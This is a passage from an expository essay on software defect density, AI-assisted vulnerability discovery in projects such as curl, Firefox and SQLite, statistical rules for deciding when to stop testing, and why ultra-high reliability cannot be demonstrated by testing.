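Engineers often summarize a program's quality by its defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. They can't count the remaining defects without finding them first, so published densities vary in what they measure. Some include defects found before release, and others only those found afterward. Some count warnings from a static analyzer, a tool that examines code without running it, and a few are estimates of the defects that remain.

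The choice matters a lot for curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks. It has 176,000 lines of C, excluding blank lines, and more than 20 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, gives counts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The last column shows each count divided by the size of the code.

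| What the count covers | Number | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| All bug fixes in 29 years, to April 2026 | 13,922 | 79 |
| Fixes prompted by AI tools in 8 to 10 months | 200 to 300 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| All published vulnerabilities, to April 2026 | 188 | 1.1 |
| Real defects among 45 reports from one AI scan, November 2026 | 41 | 0.23 |
| Vulnerabilities among those 45 reports | 5 | 0.03 |

The highest density is about 2,800 times the lowest, and none is the density of defects still in curl. The first row includes defects in code that no longer exists, since curl's developers have written and rewritten each line about four times on average.

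### Where the famous figures come from

A lecture slide in Hofstra University's *Software Engineering* repeats the best-known defect densities: 25 bugs per 1,000 lines for standard software, 2 for good software, and fewer than 0.1 for Space Shuttle software. The slide gives neither a source nor the stage at which the bugs were counted.

Other figures are easier to trace. The Shuttle's error counts come from Charles Fishman's 1996 Fast Company article, *They Write the Right Stuff*. *Correctness by Construction* (Hall and Chapman, 2002) describes a system for issuing smart-card certificates built by Praxis, a British company that specified software in mathematical notation. *Code Complete* (McConnell, 2004) gives figures for Microsoft. Coverity, which makes a static analyzer, published a defect count for the Linux kernel in 2004. The kernel's 2026 vulnerability count comes from Linux Magazine's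 *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, and its 2026 code size comes from TechSpot (2026).

| Software | Lines of code | Defects counted | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle flight software, last 11 versions to 1996 | 420,000 in each version | 17 errors in all | 0.004 per version |
| Praxis smart-card system, first year of use | 100,000 | 4 faults found in use | 0.04 |
| Microsoft applications, in-house testing | Various | Defects found before release | 10 to 20 |
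| Microsoft applications, after release | Various | Defects in the released product | 0.5 |
| Linux kernel, 2004 | 5.7 million | 985 found by a static analyzer | 0.17 |
| Linux kernel 7.2, 2026 | About 40 million | Nearly 2,000 vulnerabilities | 0.05 |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank these systems, because Coverity's analyzer recognizes only certain patterns of error, while Microsoft's testers counted any defect they found. Microsoft's 10 to 20 describes software before release, but people sometimes quote it for finished products, even though it is at least 20 times McConnell's figure for released software.

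The Shuttle numbers have also been misreported. DevOps Coach's *What Space Shuttle Software and TeX Teach Us About Zero‑Bug Development* gives one bug per version over eleven versions but a total of 17, which can't both be right. In Fishman's article, only the last three versions had one error each. The slide's limit of 0.1 errors per thousand lines is much looser, allowing up to 42 errors in a single version.

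Even the traceable Shuttle figure probably makes the software look better than it was. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes each version as a mixture of code written over 15 years. Errors in a new version may therefore come mainly from a much smaller amount of new code, and dividing by all 420,000 lines hides this. NASA also had reason to leave some defects in place. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) explain that engineers had to weigh removing a non-critical defect against the risk that the fix would endanger a mission.

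The Linux kernel's measured defect density depends heavily on how thoroughly people search for defects. Linux Magazine reports about 500 vulnerabilities for version 6.9, roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2, and attributes the rise to better discovery rather than worse code. According to TechSpot, most of these vulnerabilities are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

### What AI tools found in old code

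Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities that the model found in Firefox as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases this rating on symptoms such as the use of memory the program has already freed, and generally doesn't build an attack to check it.

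Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another was 20. Mozilla's engineers wrote that they had not found all the remaining bugs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more vulnerabilities by November.

Published vulnerability counts can also rise when a company changes how it reports bugs. Mozilla used to group memory bugs it found internally under one identifier but now publishes a separate advisory for each. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to publish vulnerabilities they discover internally.

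The curl project is the best source on how many bug reports turn out to be real, because its developers check each one and publish their verdicts. Stenberg (bagder, 2025) gave totals for the first six years of the project's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. These totals are a baseline for two later AI scans.

| Source of reports | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Rejected |
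|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, six years to 2025 | 520 | 78 | 104 | 338 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

In the November scan, 91% of the reports identified real defects, but only 11% identified real vulnerabilities. Given that gap, maintainers would not necessarily regard as vulnerabilities all the findings that Anthropic (2026) counts as valid. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings by November 2 and confirmed 94% as valid. Another 31,590 candidates had not gone through that review, and maintainers had patched only 629 findings. *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman got 60 kernel problems with proposed fixes from a single prompt, and that about a third were wrong.

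The May scan of curl also found about twenty bugs that the model did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg was unimpressed, since earlier AI tools had led to many more fixes, though he thought new problems were slowly becoming harder to find. But in September an Anthropic researcher using the OSS Scanner reported a fault that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that it was only the third curl vulnerability since 2021 to be rated high severity, and curl's developers brought forward a release to fix it. The nearly clean scan in May was therefore poor evidence that no serious defects remained.

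Defect reports for SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs, seem to have tapered off faster. SQLite (2026) lists two patch releases in May and early June that fixed problems reported by users, followed by one in late June with fixes "mostly coming from AIs". By August there were fewer reports, and they were increasingly insignificant, according to Voss. This pattern is consistent with diminishing returns from one generation of tools, although a better AI model could lead to more reports.

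### How to tell whether the supply is running out

Stenberg proposed using the age of newly discovered vulnerabilities to test whether tools can find nearly every defect. If they can, soon only recent defects should be left to find, so the age should fall toward zero. *More views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) put the average age at about eight years, and twelve vulnerabilities had been in the code for more than twenty. In April 2026 he saw no sign of a decline, and a vulnerability reported that year set a record of 24.97 years (Stenberg, posting as bagder, 2026). But a few months is a short trial, and a powerful new tool should find many old defects at first, which would keep the average age high even if the number of remaining defects were falling quickly.

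Duplicate reports are also evidence about how many defects remain. Willy Tarreau, who has worked on the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that reports there rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years (quoted in Willison 2026). He said that most reports were now correct and that the list was receiving duplicates daily, with different people finding the same bug, which had never happened before.

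Ecologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

If two searches each find 50 faults and 40 of those are the same, the estimated total is about 63. The formula assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each search has about an 82% chance of finding each of 60 faults and a 0.1% chance of finding each of another 1,000. Two searches would again find about 50 each, with about 40 in common, so the estimate would still be about 63 when the program has 1,060 faults. The kernel's duplicates are especially weak evidence because the searches aren't independent. In an announcement that Slashdot reproduced in May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, attributed the duplication to people using the same tools.

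### Why years of use missed these faults

Fuzzers had missed one of the Firefox bugs for years. Triggering it requires an HTML table with an unusual row setting and more than 65,535 added rows. If one random test in 10,000 had the setting and, independently, one in 10,000 had enough rows, the bug would appear about once in 100 million tests. Someone who reads the code and sees that it uses a 16-bit number, which can't go above 65,535, can work out the input.

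Tests that run every line of code can still miss defects. Google's Big Sleep project used a language model to find a memory error in SQLite that depended on a sentinel value, a number reserved for a special meaning. Voss points out that SQLite's tests had exercised every branch of the faulty function many thousands of times, but never with that value in that place. BestHub's *How an LLM Discovered a Real‑World SQLite Stack Buffer Overflow* reports that the researchers then fuzzed the same program for 150 hours of processor time without finding the error. Google's continuous fuzzing service could not have found it because the service was configured without the relevant extension. SQLite's developers fixed the error before any release contained it, so the case is evidence about search methods, not about how many defects remain in old code.

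Stenberg lists several ways AI tools differ from older analyzers. They can detect code that contradicts its own comments, compare code with the specification of a network protocol, detect misuse of another library, and examine code for platforms the project cannot test. None of these checks depends on how often the code runs. The tools still find familiar kinds of error, and as of May 2026 Stenberg had not seen any of them report a new kind of vulnerability.

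Some faults depend on rare timing, and neither reading the code nor ordinary testing finds them reliably. Tsai quotes Scott Perry, an engineer who spent two years chasing an SQLite fault that corrupted databases. It was so rare that he never got an internal report, though he estimated that "about a county's worth" of customers had run into it. Antithesis, a company that sells a testing platform, describes finding and verifying the same fault in about an hour with an AI agent. But the person running the agent already knew the fault existed, which makes a search much easier.

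### A thousand rare faults or one common one

These discoveries raise the known defect density of old software, but they need not mean that it fails more often than people thought. Consider two programs, each with 100,000 lines:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 1,000 | 1 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | 10 | 0.01 |
| Fault rate of each | One failure in 10 million hours | One failure in 100 hours |
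| Failure rate of the program | 0.0001 per hour | 0.01 per hour |
| Mean time to failure | 10,000 hours | 100 hours |

Program A has a thousand times the defect density and runs a hundred times as long between failures. In general, if the faults act independently, a program's failure rate is

λ = *DL*φ̄

where *D* is the number of faults per thousand lines, *L* is the program's size in thousands of lines and φ̄ is the average fault rate. In its 1996 account of the Shuttle software, the National Research Council treats fault density as proportional to failure intensity. For a program of a given size, this is true only if φ̄ stays the same.

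Debugging lowers φ̄ because testers tend to remove the faults that cause failures most often first. AI tools can do nearly the opposite. Stenberg writes that they tend to find problems no user ever ran into, sometimes by combining options in ways nobody is likely to try. Fixing these problems lowers the defect density by a much larger proportion than it lowers the failure rate.

Defect density can at least be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate. Multiplying the estimated remaining density by the program's size gives the number of faults, which is needed to calculate Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound. For program A after 10,000 hours of use and repair, that bound is 0.037 failures per hour, about 370 times the true rate.

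Faults that rarely cause failures can become more of a problem when the software changes. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, commented on *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that some newly reported bugs had been in the code for more than ten years. He was glad to clear out this "long tail of old, non-important bugs" because a new feature could combine with one of them and make it exploitable. This is a good reason to fix them, but it concerns future reliability and security more than the present failure rate.

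### Low densities and good records

Low defect density and good performance sometimes go together, and the Space Shuttle's flight software is the strongest example. According to the National Research Council's 1996 account, no crew had needed to switch to the backup software. This record is evidence of the main program's quality, because four computers ran identical copies of it, which protected against a computer failure but not against a fault in the program.

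The process behind the software could explain both its low density and its good record. When engineers found a fault, they removed it, identified its cause, corrected the step that had let it through and searched the rest of the code for similar faults. This search removes faults before they cause any failures, including faults that would only rarely cause one. If an organization keeps using the same methods on the same kind of program, φ̄ may also stay fairly stable, and a rising density would then be a useful warning. The process was also expensive. The National Academies put the cost of developing and assuring the Shuttle's software at about $100 million a year in the early 1990s, or roughly $240 a year for each line of flight code.

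The connection between development process and software quality is too loose to support a claim about a particular program. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that a better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability, and that even an organization with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Even the Shuttle's flight software had errors that put crews' lives at risk, which Orr documents in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). His analysis helped get the software included in the program's formal risk assessment.

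Software can also have many known defects and still have a good record. The curl developers' largest set of vulnerability fixes at the time included one for a 25-year-old flaw, but Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* reported no confirmed case of the vulnerabilities being exploited.

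## When to stop testing and release

Each further hour of testing prevents fewer failures than the hour before but costs about as much. At some point another hour costs more than it saves, and a developer who cares only about money should release the program then. Okumoto and Goel turned this idea into a formula in 1980. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit them with the first release policy based on costs and benefits.

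### An hour of testing against a failure in the field

The formula uses three costs. Fixing a fault costs *c*₁ during testing and *c*₂ after release, and each hour of testing costs *c*₃, which can include the cost of delay. Programmers keep fixing faults after release, until the program goes out of service at a fixed hour *L*, counted from the start of testing. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, give the expected total cost of releasing at hour *T*:

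*C*(*T*) = *c*₁μ(*T*) + *c*₂[μ(*L*) − μ(*T*)] + *c*₃*T*

Because μ(*L*) does not depend on *T*, the derivative is

d*C*/d*T* = *c*₃ − (*c*₂ − *c*₁)λ(*T*)

One more hour of testing costs *c*₃. On average it also moves λ(*T*) failures from the field into the test, which saves *c*₂ − *c*₁ for each. The failure rate falls over time, so the total cost is lowest when

λ(*T*) = *c*₃/(*c*₂ − *c*₁)

According to Huang and Lyu, a fix usually costs about ten times as much in the field as in testing. Suppose a fix costs $1,000 in testing and $10,000 in the field, and an hour of testing costs $900. Testing should then stop when the failure rate falls to one every ten hours. If a field failure instead costs $900,000 more than a test failure, testing should continue until the rate falls to one every 1,000 hours. The table applies both thresholds to the earlier pair of curves, which differed by only six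 failures at hour 200. It assumes that the program stays in service past hour 49,950.

| Extra cost of a field failure | Failures per hour at release | Release time, Goel-Okumoto | Release time, Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 0.1 | 230 hours | 450 hours |
| $900,000 | 0.001 | 691 hours | 49,950 hours |

A tenfold increase in the cost of field failures adds 230 hours of testing under the Goel-Okumoto model, but multiplies the testing time by about ten under the Musa-Okumoto model.

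Using the wrong curve therefore costs much more when failures are expensive. In the first row, where they are cheap, the mistake costs about $63,000 if the program follows Musa and Okumoto's curve and about $118,000 if it follows Goel and Okumoto's. In the second row, where they are expensive, a manager who wrongly trusts Goel and Okumoto's curve saves $44 million on testing but pays for 211 more field failures, for a net loss of about $145 million. Wrongly trusting Musa and Okumoto's curve wastes $44 million on testing that prevents only 0.1 failures.

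A manager can avoid much of this loss by checking the failure rate before releasing. At hour 691, Musa and Okumoto's curve predicts a failure about every 15 hours, so a few more days of testing would show that Goel and Okumoto's curve was wrong. The danger is greatest when a company commits to a release date early. Confirming a very low failure rate is also expensive. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, which would cost $2.7 million here.

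The release time also depends on the fixed end of service, which makes each hour of testing replace an hour of use. If customers will instead use the program for 10,000 hours whenever it comes out, the second row's release time on Musa and Okumoto's curve drops from 49,950 hours to about 18,000. On Goel and Okumoto's curve, it stays at 691 hours because almost no failures are left by then.

If the program's initial failure rate is already below the threshold, the cheapest policy under this formula is to release the program without testing it. If the failure rate would not reach the threshold before hour *L*, the cheapest policy is never to release it.

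### Counting the faults that are left

Some stopping rules use the number of remaining faults instead of the failure rate. Forman and Singpurwalla proposed one in *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software* (1977), based on Jelinski and Moranda's model. Testers stop when the estimate of *N* is about equal to the number of faults already fixed and the likelihood function shows that the estimate is trustworthy. The second condition guards against false certainty like that in Musa's System 3, where the estimate repeatedly implied that no faults remained. The rule does not weigh the cost of testing against the cost of failures.

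In 1974, Norman Starr had already solved a version of the problem that included costs, for proofreading. NIST, the US standards agency, explains his result in a report on software testing. Suppose finding an error is worth *a* on average, the proofreader earns *b* per hour, and each error takes a random time to find, at rate μ. With *R* errors left, finding the next one takes 1/(*R*μ) hours on average and costs *b*/(*R*μ) in wages. Proofreading should therefore stop when *R* falls to *b*/(*a*μ).

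Starr's rule requires knowing how many errors there were at the start. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows removed this requirement in 1988. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains the simplest form of their rule. If a day of testing costs *f*, a fix costs *c* more after release than before, and testers have found *k* faults by day *t*, they should stop as soon as

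*k* ≤ (*f*/*c*)(e^(μ*t*) − 1)/μ

By day *t*, testers should have found a share 1 − e^(−μ*t*) of the faults, so if they have found *k*, about *k*/(e^(μ*t*) − 1) remain. Multiplying the number remaining by μ gives the current failure rate, and the rule is to stop testing when that rate falls to *f*/*c*. This is Okumoto and Goel's threshold, but with the number of faults estimated from the test record.

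The 2016 article tries the rule on a simulated program with 1,250 faults, where finding a fault before release saves only a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. Testing stops after 82 days, with 989 faults found and an estimated 261 remaining. If each fault found early saved the cost of a full day's testing, testing would last roughly 165 days and leave about 50 faults. The estimate of 261 is exactly right, which is unsurprising because the simulation gives every fault the same rate, as the rule assumes. When the rates differ, the rule can miss many rare faults, as Goel and Okumoto's curve does.

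Dalal and Mallows also worked out versions for faults that differ in cost or in how long they take to find, faults that come in clusters, and modules of varying quality. NIST calls the full method "dauntingly complex to implement" and doubts that results derived for very large numbers of faults would save money on ordinary projects. The exact rules of 1988 also require testers to know in advance how discovery times are distributed. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (Dalal and Mallows, 1990) relaxes this requirement and counts customer dissatisfaction as a cost of releasing too early. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) addresses another unrealistic assumption, that nobody changes the program during testing except to fix it.

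A more flexible method is to decide again after every fix whether to release. Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, describes a model that he and Morali published in 2003. After each repair, the developer compares the expected loss from releasing now with the expected cost of testing until the next failure and then choosing again. The model allows for bad fixes because its failure rate can rise or fall after a repair. The calculation is difficult because the value of continuing to test depends on every later decision.

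### Releasing when the program meets a target

A developer who can't put a price on failures can set a reliability target instead. Ross (1985), in *The Stopping Rule Problem*, proposed estimating the current failure rate and using it to decide when the software is ready. A target can also cover a period after release. In a Poisson model, the probability of no failure in the first *w* hours of use, which *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses for a warranty period, is

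*R* = e^(−[μ(*T* + *w*) − μ(*T*)])

For a 95% chance of no failure in the first 100 hours after release, the program needs 712 hours of testing under Goel and Okumoto's model and about 97,400 under Musa and Okumoto's. Setting a release date by a reliability target therefore depends on the choice of model as much as setting it by a cost formula does.

*Cost-Reliability Optimal Release Policies for Software Systems* (Yamada and Osaki, 1985) combines the two methods by minimizing cost subject to a reliability requirement. With the costs and curves used here, this means releasing at the cheapest time or when the program meets the reliability target, whichever is later. If a field failure costs an extra $9,000, the cheapest release time on Goel and Okumoto's curve is hour 230, but the 95% target delays release to hour 712. Choosing a target therefore implicitly sets a cost for a field failure.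 Here that cost is about $1.1 million extra, because only then would hour 712 be the cheapest release time.

*Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992) is a panel discussion in which engineers from Motorola and AT&T described their experience. Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola used a simplified method based on reliability models to decide whether software was ready, and his company had applied such methods to hundreds of releases. He said that these methods and other initiatives had together cut reported defects in released code a hundredfold in four years, so the methods' own contribution is unclear. He considered confidence intervals "almost valueless" because test time varies for so many reasons that a realistic interval would be too wide to use. James Yu of AT&T pointed out that serious failures such as outages seldom happen during testing, so the models have little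 data on the failures that matter most.

Safety regulators often impose a stricter rule and reject any program with a known fault. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this rule for a nuclear reactor's protection system. The target was 99% confidence that the system would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which requires 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the system fails, engineers fix the fault and start another test, but it isn't obvious how long that test should be.

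Repeating the same test after a failure ignores the evidence from that failure. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has about a 1% chance of passing each test, so with enough attempts it would pass even if nobody fixed anything. Littlewood and Wright kept the earlier evidence and gave no credit for the repair, since the fault might have contributed very little to the failure rate. Under their rule, a system with one recorded failure needs 6,635 demands in total. If the failure occurred on demand 1,000, the next test must run for 5,635 demands, but if it occurred on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more are needed.

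Littlewood and Wright preferred a target that directly concerns future use, such as a 99% chance of getting through the next 46 demands. This target starts with a test of 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so the second test is always longer than the first. They acknowledged that even this was not cautious enough, because their model leaves out the possibility that a bad repair makes the system worse, by any amount.

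### Estimating the chance of something new

Testers can also estimate the remaining risk without choosing a growth curve. The Good-Turing estimator, which *STADS* (2018) applies to fuzzing, uses the number of different events that have occurred exactly once. If there are *f*₁ such events in *n* random tests, the estimated probability that the next test will produce an event nobody has seen is

*Û* = *f*₁/*n*

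Any of the tests could have come last. The last test's event is new only if no other test produced it, which means it was seen exactly once. The share of tests whose events were seen only once therefore estimates how often a test reveals something new.

The same reasoning works for faults that cause failures at constant rates. The expected number of faults that have caused exactly one failure by time *t* is

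Σλᵢ*t*e^(−λᵢ*t*)

which is *t* times the failure rate in Miller's family of models. Dividing the number of faults seen once by *t* therefore estimates what the program's failure rate would be after programmers fixed every fault found so far. Nobody has to guess how the fault rates are distributed. But testers have to keep counting failures from known faults, for example by continuing to run an unfixed copy. If they remove each fault after its first failure, every fault has been seen once, and the formula gives only the average failure rate to date.

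For the earlier program with a hundred frequent faults and a hundred rare ones, the Good-Turing estimate at hour 1,000 is correct on average, while a Goel-Okumoto curve that ignores the rare faults is far too optimistic. But the Good-Turing estimate from any one test depends on whether testers happened to see one of the rare faults. There is about a 36% chance that no fault has been seen exactly once, in which case the estimate would be zero.

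In fuzzing, the events are usually paths through the program. *STADS* gives an example in which the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path was 7 in a million after 12 hours and 0.8 in a million after 24. If an undiscovered vulnerability lies on a path the fuzzer hasn't taken, these figures are also upper estimates of the chance that the next input reveals it. The estimates can be positive even when the fuzzer has never caused a crash, whereas dividing crashes by tests would give zero. But at 1,000 inputs per second, a chance of 0.8 in a million still means a new path about every 21 minutes.

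*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using this estimate for security certificates, with a certification company setting the highest residual risk it will accept. The estimate would apply only to attackers with no more resources than the assessor and no better fuzzer. This is a serious restriction because new methods have often found faults that years of fuzzing missed. The estimator also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but many fuzzers use earlier results to change the inputs they generate.

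One possible stopping rule compares the code a fuzzer has reached with an estimate of all the code it could reach. Researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates, since the true total is generally unknown for real programs. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check their reliability. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) deals with fuzzers that look for large differences in resource use between runs of a program. It uses the statistics of extreme events to estimate the largest difference from those already observed, which helps testers decide when to stop.

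Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* recommends fuzzing until the cost of finding and handling the next bug exceeds the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that outsiders find or exploit it. If a response costs $100,000, the chance is 20%, and handling a bug internally costs $5,000, fuzzing should stop after $15,000 of work without a new bug. The count restarts whenever a bug appears. This rule is easy to apply but can end the search too early by chance. If the next bug would take $5,000 to find on average, there is still a 5% chance of spending $15,000 without finding it.

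From a security standpoint, the article recommends fuzzing "indefinitely". Böhme and Falk showed that each new vulnerability takes exponentially more machines to find. A company that watches its costs will therefore stop at some point, but an attacker with state funding and no need for profit can continue.

### When a failure cannot be undone

Okumoto and Goel's formula assumes that the developer can pay for a field failure, fix the fault and carry on. If a failure could kill people or destroy the company, *c*₂ has no obvious limit. As it grows, the acceptable failure rate approaches zero and the release time passes any fixed end of service, so under the formula the software should never be released. Dalal and Mallows's rule leads to the same result, because the acceptable number of remaining faults falls to zero. People nevertheless release aircraft software and reactor protection systems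 because using them has benefits, which Okumoto and Goel's formula includes only as a cost of delay.

When even one failure is unacceptable, the relevant quantity is the probability of at least one failure during the program's service:

1 − e^(−[μ(*L*) − μ(*T*)])

A release time that is optimal when failures are expensive but recoverable can be far too early when any failure is unacceptable. On Goel and Okumoto's curve, a program released after 691 hours of testing has about a 10% chance of ever failing again. On Musa and Okumoto's, a program released after 49,950 hours of testing and used for another 50,000 is expected to fail about 35 times. Reducing the chance of any failure over 50,000 hours of use to one in a million would take about 1,840 hours of testing on the first curve and 285 million years on the second.

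The test record may not show how many failures are catastrophic. Suppose that 999 field failures in 1,000 cost an extra $9,000 each and the other costs $900 million. The average is then about $909,000, which justifies slightly more testing than the second row of the first table. But there is a 90% chance that none of the first 100 failures is catastrophic. In that case, a team that estimated the average cost from those failures would get $9,000 and release at hour 230 or 450, depending on the curve, instead of hour 692 or about 50,450.

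## What testing can show about ultra-high reliability

A required reliability is ultra-high when no feasible test could show that a system meets it. A program that fails on average once in a million hours will pass a 1,000-hour test 99.9% of the time, but one that fails a hundred times as often will still pass 90% of the time, so passing is weak evidence of the lower failure rate. Achieving a very low failure rate is therefore a different problem from demonstrating it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even if engineers achieved such a rate, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

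### Where one in a billion comes from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the best-known requirement to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the design of aircraft systems. This suggested a limit of one severe accident from system design per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that at most 100 possible system failures in an aircraft could be catastrophic. Dividing the limit equally among these gave a limit of one per billion hours for each.

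The figure sounds absurd only for a single aircraft. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, quotes a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye that considers a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year. If each of 100 types of catastrophic failure occurs at the permitted rate, the fleet should have one catastrophic failure in a little over 30 years, which Lloyd and Tye considered close to "virtually never". Fleets have since grown, and Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s. Over 30 years, 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 900 million hours. A single type of failure occurring at the permitted rate would then have a 59% chance of happening at least once.

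### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to verify ultra-high reliability by direct testing. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
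|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system is usually idle. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. But flight control software processes ten or more inputs every second, so a tenth of a second per test saves nothing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test equipment recognizes every failure.

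Growth models reduce the testing time, but by far too little. For the six NASA programs that Nagel and Skrivan had repeatedly debugged, Butler and Finelli extended the straight line of log failure rate against number of fixes down to the required level. For one program, the line reached that level after 23 fixes, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. These times are about 2 to 25 times shorter than a direct test of a single copy would take, and they assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

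Engineers can also run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and use the majority output, but the gain in reliability depends almost entirely on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails independently on one execution in a million, at least two fail on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. If the versions always fail on the same inputs, the extra versions don't help, and the system fails about once in 280 hours.

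Knight and Leveson's 27 student programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

Testing more reliable versions would not establish whether they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure, and an engineer who inferred independence would overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence but never confirm it at the level required.

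### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, and nobody has any other information about it. Littlewood and Strigini assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the probability of this clean record is e^(−λ*t*₀). To represent ignorance, they start by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem then gives λ the probability density

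*p*(λ | no failures) = *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀)

The chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), averaged over this density:

∫ e^(−λ*t*) *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

This equals one half when *t* = *t*₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. A program must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of running for another billion.

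Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with real prior beliefs. This observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 45.8% before the test, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

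Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation reached a similarly discouraging result for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A car with that fatality rate would have a chance of about e^(−*n* × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) of driving *n* miles without a fatality, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A company would therefore need 275 million fatality-free miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. By the same method, one fatality would raise the total to about 435 million. The calculation assumes that neither the car nor its driving conditions change over those miles.

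### After the last fix

A program's operating record is evidence about the version that was running. Suppose a program runs for a million hours, fails once and is then fixed. If the fix has one chance in 1,000 of introducing a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average, this possibility alone adds 0.00001 failures per hour to the expected failure rate. That is ten times the rate estimated from the million hours. Those hours provide no evidence against the new fault because they came before the fix.

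Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm a bad fix can do is "unbounded", so a safety case cannot treat the fix as a small correction. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. For example, 1,000 hours without a failure after the fix would practically rule out a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours, but would be little evidence against one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, hold that testers must start again after any change, unless they can justify keeping the earlier data. Testers therefore face an awkward choice near the end of testing, because removing a known fault also discards much of the evidence about the rest of the program.

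### A program that may have no faults

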